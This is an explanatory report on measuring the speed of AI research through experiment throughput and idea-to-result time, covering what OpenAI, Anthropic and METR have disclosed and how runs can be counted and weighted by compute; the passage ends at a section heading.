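# Experiment throughput and idea-to-result time as measures of AI research speed

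## The research loop and what the two measures record

Experiment throughput and idea-to-result time are two measures of the speed of machine-learning research. Experiment throughput is the number of experiments that a developer, or its average researcher, completes in a given period. Idea-to-result time, or cycle time, is the calendar time from stating a hypothesis to either reaching a validated result or deciding to drop the idea. A validated result is a finding that has passed a stated check, such as repeated runs, a test at larger scale, or adoption in training a main model.

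Interest in the two measures comes from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which now use their own AI systems to do AI research and say that this speeds it up. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how fast a laboratory can run experiments, how many it can run at once and how soon the results come back. If that is right, a log of experiments should show an acceleration well before a better model comes out. OpenAI's more guarded *Research acceleration* (2026) reported a rise in experiments per active experimenter but warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such figures.

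### How an improvement reaches a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them step by step until the model performs well. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. For the most compute-intensive models, it has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People who manage computing clusters more often count GPU-hours. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most of this arithmetic, and a GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour. A chip waiting for data uses up GPU-hours but performs hardly any FLOP, so the same number of GPU-hours can correspond to different amounts of computation.

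A run is one job that trains or evaluates a model on a cluster. An experiment is the run or set of runs that tests one hypothesis. Many experiments need several runs. In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a method at a time to find out which ones improve its performance. In a hyperparameter sweep, they repeat the training with different values of a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

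*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, sorts AI research and development work into six phases. Researchers *decide* what to work on and where to put resources, *design* the idea and its test, *build* the code and datasets, *run* the training and evaluation jobs, *analyse* the results, and *communicate* findings and decisions to everyone else. Epoch AI divides these phases into more than sixty tasks and lists inputs and outputs for each phase. For the run phase, the input might be a benchmark with its supporting code, and the output a set of final results. OpenAI has since used the same six phases to classify the work its researchers hand to coding agents (AI programs that write and run code with some independence).

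In practice, researchers repeat phases and do them out of order. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who described everyday tasks such as trying out an architectural change, reproducing an error and checking the logs of a training run for problems. Researchers often return to the start after analysis because the results suggest new ideas. They also have to retest gains found on small models, which can be much larger or smaller on big ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. By contrast, Anthropic reports that its agents found a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but the result did not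 transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The last step is to merge the improvement into a core model, which OpenAI describes as the goal of much of AI research. By its account, researchers have to design the improvement, create evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and finally include it in a core training run. A failure at any of these points can hold up the whole loop.

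### One idea, from hypothesis to merge

Suppose a researcher suspects that a new learning-rate schedule, which sets how a model's updates shrink during training, would let the model reach the same performance with 5% less compute. The figures in this example are invented, but the sequence of steps is typical.

| Day | Event | Runs on the cluster | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher writes down the hypothesis and the test | none | clock starts |
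| 3 | The code is ready; a sweep tries the old and new schedules at five learning rates each | 10 submitted | running |
| 4 | One run crashes and the researcher resubmits it | 10 completed, 1 failed | running |
| 6 | The new schedule saves 6%; an ablation tests its two parts separately | 2 completed | running |
| 8 | The team approves a comparison at 30 times the compute per run | 2 submitted | running |
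| 12 | The large runs start after four days in the queue | none | running |
| 17 | The large runs finish | 2 completed | running |
| 20 | The team finds a 3% saving and accepts it | none | clock stops, if a larger-scale test is the check |
| 32 | The schedule enters the recipe for the next main model | none | clock stops, if adoption is the check |

The cluster has processed 15 runs, of which 14 finished. Under the definition above, they count as one experiment because they all relate to the same hypothesis. A researcher who treated the sweep, the ablation and the large comparison as separate tests would report three experiments. Cycle time is 20 or 32 days, depending on which check counts as validation. If one small run is one unit of compute, the two large runs used 60 of the 72 units in the completed runs. Some people weight their counts by compute because of imbalances like this.

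If the saving had vanished at the larger scale, the team would have dropped the idea on day 20. Throughput would still have risen by one experiment, and the team would still have logged a cycle time of 20 days. Neither measure alone distinguishes a success from a well-run failure. This matters because failures are common. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an automated research system whose developers generated about ten ideas to find one that would beat a published baseline. Human reviewers filtered out some, others did not outperform the baseline, and one succeeded.

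### How throughput and cycle time fit together

The two measures are linked by a simple identity. If a laboratory starts ideas about as fast as it finishes them, and each idea gets one experiment, then

$$\text{experiment throughput} = \frac{\text{ideas in progress}}{\text{average cycle time}}.$$

With 600 ideas in progress and an average cycle time of 30 days, the laboratory completes 20 experiments a day. If AI tools let its researchers work on 1,200 ideas at once, and crowding on the cluster lengthened the average cycle to 40 days, it would complete 30 a day. Throughput would rise by half, but the average idea would take a third longer.

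*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) gives a small example of throughput rising while each agent waits longer between results. AI agents proposed and tested changes to training code, and the study split the time for one trial into running, evaluation, queueing and logging. A single agent completed 2.26 trials an hour, or one roughly every 27 minutes. Ten specialist agents together completed 18.15 an hour, about 80% of a perfect tenfold speedup, but each agent took roughly 33 minutes per trial.

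Waiting for results also holds research back because researchers use one result to choose the next experiment. Researchers who run ten experiments in sequence have nine chances to change their plans, which they lose by running all ten at once. The same study notes that feedback improves its agents' later proposals only if enough outcomes arrive within the same search. A developer that reported throughput without cycle time would hide this effect, perhaps unintentionally.

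### From activity to progress

The inputs to AI research are staff, compute and AI tools, which produce activity in the form of code and experiments. Some of this activity yields validated results, which lead to algorithmic progress once they are merged. Algorithmic progress is the outcome people care about, and it means the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a benchmark score that took $10^{24}$ FLOP last year takes half as much this year, efficiency has doubled.

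An increase at one link can shrink before it reaches the next. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how this could happen with code, in a note on the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. One of its models treats research output $Y$ as a product of two ingredients,

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta},$$

where $q_n$ is the quantity of code, $q_o$ the quantity of everything else that research requires, and $\beta$ the share of working time that goes to coding. Take a share of 0.4 for illustration. Ten times as much code, with nothing else changed, then gives $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5 times as much research.

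Validated results also contribute unequally to progress. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. Both accounts can be true, because most improvements can be small even if a few large ones produce most of the gains. This makes it hard to infer progress from a count of experiments, which would give the one that established the Transformer the same weight as a tweak worth 1%. The study covers only pre-training, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, so the gains from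 later stages may be spread more evenly.

Economists describe the strength of each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws AI progress as a graph of inputs and outputs and shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. Elasticities also multiply along a chain. If 10% more experiments bring 5% more validated results, and 10% more validated results bring 5% more progress, then 10% more experiments bring only about 2.5% more progress.

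Measuring only the final outcome of research would be slow and imprecise, though simpler than measuring the intermediate steps. Nobody can see what a merged improvement has done for a main model until that model has been trained and tested. Even then, the estimates are loose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on a common capability scale and estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This figure comes from dividing the yearly gain in capability at constant compute (0.297 units) by the gain from multiplying compute by about 2.7 (0.168 units), then taking the exponential. But the plausible range for the yearly gain is about 0.1 to 0.5 units, which converts to a yearly fall in required compute of roughly 2 to 20 times. That range is too wide to reveal a 50% increase in the speed of a developer's research.

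Measures of outcomes also combine several causes of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from 2025, uses a measure called effective compute, which deliberately combines spending and ingenuity. A model trained with twice the compute, on algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, counts as a fourfold advance. Measures of efficiency alone do not fully separate the causes either. Chan and colleagues point out that an observed gain may come from better algorithms, better data or more training compute, and that the growth in compute may have nothing to do with automated research.

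Activity data have the opposite strengths. A cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, can log every run on the day it happens, and a developer can compare this month with last. Outsiders have little other evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged the existing evidence insufficient to track the automation of AI research and noted that almost all of it came from patchy, voluntary company releases. The danger is that people will choose a measure because it is convenient, which Epoch AI calls streetlighting, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because that is where the light is. OpenAI concedes that its own activity figures are easy to collect and hard to interpret.

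Progress over a period is roughly the number of experiments completed, times the share that yield validated results, times the average gain from each of those results. A count of experiments measures only the first factor. If AI tools make experiments so easy to run that researchers test ideas they would once have rejected without testing, the count can double while the validated share halves, and the models improve no faster than before.

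## What AI companies have disclosed about their research activity

OpenAI has published a data series close to experiment throughput, the number of experiments per active experimenter from January 2025 onwards. Its post of 6 September 2026 reported that this number rose through 2026 and was highest in August. The post described the rise without giving its size, so the wording could fit an increase of 20% or a fivefold one.

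The company noted that experiments rose together with the use of Codex, its coding agent, and that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025. This correlation doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase. If experiments and compute per person both doubled, and the average experiment stayed the same size, the whole increase needed the extra compute. It may also have needed agents to write the code for the additional experiments, but the number of experiments would be the same either way. Comparing teams that adopted Codex at different times but had similar growth in compute would give better evidence of the agent's effect.

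The record month, August, was also unusual because OpenAI had restricted work on its newest models after a security incident in July and had moved some of its hardware to other models. The mix of experiments that month may therefore have differed from the mix in earlier months.

### Who is an active experimenter?

OpenAI's September post defines "researcher" as any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, but it does not define "experiment" or "active experimenter". An active experimenter is presumably someone who launched at least one experiment in the period. If so, the average excludes everyone who launched none, and it can change even when the total number of experiments does not.

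The invented figures below show how, for an organisation with 100 researchers.

| Month | Experiments | Active experimenters | Per active experimenter | Per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Occasional experimenters hand their work to colleagues | 600 | 40 | 15 | 6 |
| Instead, 20 newcomers start running two experiments each | 640 | 80 | 8 | 6.4 |

In the second row, the measure rises by half even though the organisation runs no more experiments. In the third row, agents have made experiments easy enough for newcomers to run, so the organisation runs more of them, but the measure falls. OpenAI could rule out both effects by publishing the total number of experiments and the number of people it divides that total by.

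Agents that launch runs themselves make the denominator harder to interpret. If an agent uses its researcher's account, its runs are logged under the researcher's name, and the measure becomes the number of experiments each person oversees. If agents have their own accounts, the company must decide whether to exclude their runs, assign them to a person or count each agent as an experimenter. Counting agents as experimenters could lower the average even as the laboratory did far more work.

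According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November update, more than two-thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10% were running at least sixteen. In the update, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 35% of those that involved launching them. A count of every launch could therefore include many faulty ones.

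### How much agents work, and how well

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agent runtime each) for every human workday. Before June, total agent runtime was below total human working time. The November update put the figure at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5.

Runtime measures how long agents work, whether or not the work produces anything useful. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug that a person would fix in one counts as a full agent-workday, and so do eight agents that each spend an hour trying the same fix. The ratio still shows that researchers have reorganised their days around agents, which makes it more plausible that agents contributed to the record number of experiments.

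Spending has grown just as quickly. At API prices, the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The 90th percentile rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to these data for Epoch AI and found a doubling time of about a month. Because the figures are in dollars, some of the growth could come from researchers choosing more expensive models.

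Figures like these easily become unclear when others repeat them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise since December in "output" for the typical research employee. The sentence is about agent usage, so "output" probably means text that agents generated, but a reader could easily take it to mean research.

Success rates are a more relevant measure. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The company also warned in November that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement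 if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

OpenAI warns that progress will probably lag behind such metrics because of bottlenecks. As agents take over some tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate fill more of the researchers' time and limit the pace. Compute limits it too. If a ten-day project includes four days of coding, and agents make the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 days, a speedup of about 1.6 times.

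### Anthropic's code and survey figures

Anthropic's best-known figure comes from an essay reporting that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025 instead. Code per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and climbed during 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and make the multiple a little smaller.

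Anthropic divides the amount of merged code by the number of active contributors. Thomas Kwa, who analysed the figure in a July 2026 METR note, quotes Anthropic's definition of an active contributor as "a distinct author in the trailing twelve months". Someone who merges one small change therefore stays in the average for a year. If salespeople start contributing code because of agents, the average falls unless they merge as much as the engineers do.

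Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The figure may also be a poor guide to experiment activity, because it counts only code merged into the company's shared codebase. A researcher can run fifty experiments with a script that is never merged, and an engineer can merge thousands of lines unrelated to any experiment. In another July post, METR (2026) made the broader point that code production is hard to map to research productivity.

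Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then a new Anthropic model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded optional work that people took on only because AI made it easy.

Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers were using older tools and had less practice with them, so the size of the error may not carry over to Anthropic, but people's sense of their own speed is clearly unreliable.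 In May, METR (2026) raised related objections to a different Anthropic survey, on how staff used its models, criticising the number of respondents and the coarseness and framing of the questions.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model in October estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That was about double what they had reported a few months earlier with the model Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

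### From lines of code to research output

Kwa's note is an attempt to work out what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole. His quantity of interest is researcher uplift, $U$, the factor by which a researcher's total effective output has grown. The simplest version uses the formula in the previous section. If AI speeds up nothing except coding, then

$$U = M^{\beta},$$

where $M$ is the growth in code and $\beta$ the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, uplift is about 2.83.

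That version makes an assumption about how easily code can stand in for other work. Kwa relaxes it with a more general production function,

$$Y = \left[\beta\, q_n^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\, q_o^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

As before, $Y$ is research output, $q_n$ is code and $q_o$ is everything else. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, extra code is nearly useless without more of everything else. A large $\sigma$ means that one can easily replace the other, like butter and margarine. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the formula approaches the simple version.

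Nobody knows the right value of $\sigma$ for AI research, so Kwa tried several and asked what else would have to be true for code output to rise eightfold.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
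| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes because the model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. If code is of little use without other work, they spend less time coding once it becomes faster. Total code can then rise eightfold only if each hour of coding becomes far more productive, which leaves a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, they spend most of the day coding and need a much smaller speedup per hour to reach the same eightfold rise. Kwa thinks the top row is implausible because it would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend almost no time on code.

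This stability is partly luck. The first-order effect of $\sigma$ on the estimate disappears when code output grows by $e^2$, or about 7.4 times, and Anthropic's figure is close to that. If the true increase were 4.4 times, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 would lower the estimate by about 6%.

The uplift estimate is much more sensitive to $\beta$, the coding share. Kwa fixed it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable, and he writes that a more thorough analysis should vary it. In the simple version, a coding share of 40% gives an uplift of 2.3, and a share of one third gives 2. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they adopted agents.

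Agents probably also help more with less important code, such as a throwaway plotting script, than with code that a large training run depends on. After allowing for this, Kwa estimated an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

He gives three plausible ways for the truth to be below 2:

- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Taking 1.83 as a rough middle value reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4, and uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.
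- Researchers may be producing code that they barely need. Kwa mentions a colleague's web interface for watching agents, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for the sake of one sanity check.
- People may simply enjoy coding with agents and spend more time on it than the research requires. This would break the assumption on which the table rests.

There are also reasons for a higher figure, mainly that AI surely helps with some research work besides coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The note is Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

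An uplift of 2.83 would speed up AI progress by less than a factor of 2.83, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77. This lower figure could reconcile Kwa's note with Anthropic's statement in April that the speed-up in its progress from AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling.

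A survey at OpenAI provides another rough check. It asked 101 members of the company's research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. A team equally willing to lose 40% of its people or its agents values the agents as multiplying its labour by about 1.7 ($1/0.6 \approx 1.7$). Under Greenblatt's rule, that would make research about 1.3 times as fast, and the answer about compute implies about 1.2 times.

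These figures are far below Kwa's, and even further below what Anthropic's staff reported. The comparison is loose because the companies differ, the trade was hypothetical, and some respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none. Respondents may also dislike losing colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. But to answer a question about trade-offs, respondents had to weigh agents against something whose value they know.

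### Automation shares and outside access

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index and reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude took over a quarter of all experiments and finished each in the time a person would have needed, the index would rise while throughput and cycle time stayed the same. Tools that halved the time for every experiment but left people in charge would not change the index.

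METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

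This is a measure of outcomes, so it avoids many of the problems of counting code or experiments, but it has others. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both could be partly right, since spending also covers staff, data and compute for experiments.

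Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he promised a separate analysis by Anthropic. His objection also applies to experiment logs, at least those that reveal what the experiments were about, but it is much weaker for a total count of experiments or their median duration.

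OpenAI has been more open about outcomes. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods and versions differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is far smaller than the elevenfold rise in agent-workdays. OpenAI has also released figures for its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict text. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure does not capture the later stages of training.

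Google has disclosed less. According to Naam, it published a chart showing how often its agents succeed at internal tasks of different lengths, but only for a single period. He puts the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time at around nine minutes, compared with an adjusted figure of sixteen minutes for OpenAI. The chart helps show what agents can do for a researcher, but it doesn't show how many experiments Google runs in a given time.

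### Anecdotes in place of cycle times

Neither OpenAI's September post nor Anthropic's June essay contains a measured idea-to-result time. The companies instead describe single tasks. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* describes how the researcher Aidan McLaughlin uses Codex to turn hypotheses about training data into interactive charts. The hour ends when the dashboard is ready, and whatever he sees there still has to be tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that agents have cut the time it takes to test experimental tools at OpenAI from several days to one.

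Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, and that this would normally have taken two to three days. In another case, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic lists these fixes among the work that would not otherwise have happened, so they saved much less than four years of research time, and possibly none.

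Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These figures are not cycle times, because they measure how much faster the finished code runs and not how long Claude took to write it. Anthropic also warns against reading them as speedups of real training.

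The accounts help identify where research time went. Several concern debugging. OpenAI also reports that fewer researchers now post in one of its main internal help channels, and that one team has stopped holding office hours. Researchers who used to wait for a colleague's answer may now get one from an agent in minutes. To measure idea-to-result time, OpenAI would need start and end dates for a sample of ideas, including unsuccessful ones.

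## How to count experiments of unequal size

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's numbers during training, works better than the old one. They try it with 50 combinations of settings, restart three runs that crash, and then test all 50 finished models on a benchmark. The researcher has tested one hypothesis with 50 training runs, while the cluster's scheduler has logged 53 training jobs and 50 evaluation jobs. Their employer could truthfully report 1, 50, 53 or 103 experiments.

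Software for managing experiments has no standard definition of a single experiment. In Lab, a package for testing algorithms on benchmarks, one experiment usually contains many runs, and an example in the documentation has 20, from two algorithms with ten settings each. AIchor's *How Experiments Work* describes a platform where every submission is an experiment, and a programmer can trigger one by uploading code with a specially formatted message. In ClearML's *Any Specific Reason For Modelling Experiments As Separate Tasks*, a user of the company's tracking tool asks why it stores each experiment separately, and someone asks in reply whether a new experiment begins when you change a parameter, the data or the code. A developer that moved from Lab to AIchor and submitted its runs one by one could report 20 times as many experiments for the same research.

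Real projects show the same ambiguity. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an AI agent work on improving an image-recognition model for about ten weeks. The agent tested roughly 100 hypotheses and submitted roughly 150 jobs, of which 130 ran for at least five minutes. These counts are fairly close because the agent had instructions to change one thing and run one job at a time. The counts differ much more in *FML-bench* (2026), which compares six AI research agents on 18 tasks and runs each agent three times on each task. This work could be counted as one study, as 324 runs or, because each run had a budget of 100 optimisation steps, as up to 32,400 steps.

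### Rules for grouping runs

The hypothesis is the most useful unit for experiment throughput. Cycle time also starts with a hypothesis, so both measures then refer to the same thing. Marin, an open project that trains language models, defines an experiment as a "unit of inquiry" with a particular hypothesis or goal, and gives each one its own public discussion page. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* has one entry for a sweep that looked for the best settings of one optimiser in three situations, and one for each of several data tests that brought no major improvement. Counting jobs would give a higher total, because Marin researchers launch an experiment as one small job that then starts others on faster chips.

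Even a well-organized list of experiments can lead to a wrong count. Marin's list has an entry about learning-rate schedules under two headings, so anyone counting lines would count that experiment twice.

For the cases that come up most often, counting by hypothesis leads to these rules:

- Runs that differ only in their settings or random starting values belong to one experiment if they inform the same decision. Someone who asks about 50 learning rates separately still has one question.
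- A restarted run is the same run. The compute lost in the crash adds to the experiment's size, since the laboratory paid for it.
- An evaluation belongs to the experiment that produced the model. Testing existing models to answer a new question is an experiment of its own, but an automatic check of every saved model isn't.
- A larger test of the same idea extends the experiment and doesn't start a new one.
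- Trial runs that only check whether the code works don't count, and neither do runs that calibrate the hardware.
- An agent's job counts on the same terms as a person's. Someone, human or AI, must have written down the hypothesis before the launch, and the log should record who launched it.

Whether failed trial runs count as experiments can noticeably change the total. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that completed more than 500 experiment cycles in about a month, and 18% of its trial runs failed before training began. If every cycle included one trial run, counting all cycles would give a total 22% higher than counting only those that went on to train a model.

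Experiments run by agents that search continuously are the hardest to count. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent modify the training code of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. Critics objected that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically try many model designs and settings. If they are right, the 700 experiments are runs in one very large sweep. Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments, which makes each trial more like a researcher's hypothesis. Both descriptions are partly true, so a developer would do best to report such trials separately. Otherwise it could replace its sweeps with agents and appear to test hundreds of times as many ideas.

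Even when people agree on what counts as one experiment, experiments can differ greatly in size. Karpathy's agent averaged about one experiment every four minutes, while Safdar and Saadeldin's tested about ten hypotheses a week. By raw count, Karpathy's was about 245 times as fast. But Karpathy set a fixed time limit for each experiment, whereas the median run by Safdar and Saadeldin's agent took two and a half hours and the longest took six days.

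### Weighting by compute

A compute-weighted count gives larger experiments more weight:

$$N(a) = \sum_i \left(\frac{c_i}{c_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{a}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the compute that experiment $i$ used, $c_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount, and the exponent $a$ sets how quickly the weight grows with size. At $a = 0$ every experiment has a weight of 1, and $N$ is the raw count. At $a = 1$ an experiment with 100 times the compute has 100 times the weight, and $N$ is total compute. At $a = 0.5$ the same experiment has 10 times the weight. The choice of $c_{\text{ref}}$ doesn't affect growth rates, as long as it stays the same from year to year.

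In an invented example, a laboratory runs 100 experiments of size 1 and 10 of size 100 in its first year, and 1,000 of size 1 and 5 of size 100 in its second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments of size 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Experiments of size 100 | 10 | 5 | half |
| $N(0)$, the raw count | 110 | 1,005 | 9.1 times |
| $N(0.5)$ | 200 | 1,050 | 5.25 times |
| $N(1)$, total compute | 1,100 | 1,500 | 1.36 times |

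For $a = 0.5$, the first year's total is 100 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 200, because the square root of 100 is 10. From the same records, the laboratory could announce either a ninefold increase in experiments or an increase of about a third. All three weighted counts rise, so a reader could not tell from them that the number of large experiments has halved.

Total compute, $N(1)$, tracks spending and adds no information about speed. Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental compute as an input to algorithmic improvement, alongside human labour and the compute that runs AI agents. A developer that doubles its research cluster and keeps it equally busy doubles $N(1)$, even if every idea takes as long to test as before.

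Total compute does have one advantage, which is that nobody can inflate it by regrouping runs. If a laboratory splits an experiment into $k$ equal parts and reports each separately, their combined weight is

$$k\left(\frac{c}{k\,c_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{a} = k^{1-a}\left(\frac{c}{c_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{a}.$$

Splitting the 50-run sweep into 50 separate experiments would multiply its contribution by 50 at $a = 0$ and by about 7 at $a = 0.5$, but would not change it at $a = 1$. The lower the exponent, the more the result depends on the rules for grouping runs into experiments.

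### Choosing the exponent

One way to choose $a$ is to ask researchers how many small experiments they would accept in place of a large one. If they would need at least ten experiments of size 1 to give up one of size 100, their exponent is 0.5. If they would need at least 30, it is about 0.74. Their answers would depend on the question they were studying. Someone comparing two data filters may learn nearly as much from a small run as from a large one, but someone studying a fault that appears only in large models would learn nothing from any number of small runs.

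Statistics doesn't supply a natural value of $a$ either, because two standard ways to describe precision give different values. Suppose a team repeats a run with different random starting values and averages the results. Four times as many repeats halve the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average, so valuing an experiment by how far it shrinks the standard error gives $a = 0.5$. The same increase cuts the variance, the square of the standard error, to a quarter, so valuing the experiment by how far it shrinks the variance gives $a = 1$.

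A developer could instead fit the exponent to its own history. If experiments with 100 times the compute have produced 10 times the average gain, $a$ is 0.5. But researchers don't choose ideas for large experiments at random. Karpathy expects laboratories to have agents tune small models and then promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger scales. Part of the gain measured in large experiments then comes from the screening done in small ones, which makes the fitted exponent too high.

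One argument for $a = 1$ is economic. If managers divide compute sensibly, an extra GPU-hour should be worth about the same in a large experiment as in a small one, because otherwise they would move it. Compute would then be a fair guide to value. This works for whole experiments only if the benefit of extra compute diminishes in the same way at every size. The argument also requires managers to know roughly what an experiment is worth before running it.

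The exponent $a$ can also be greater than 1. If one large experiment can reveal something that no number of small ones would, its weight should grow faster than its compute. In the invented example, any exponent above about 1.13 turns the increase into a decline. Whether research activity rose or fell therefore depends on a judgement about what large experiments are worth, and someone who reports only a raw count has made that judgement without stating it.

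### When efficiency lowers the count

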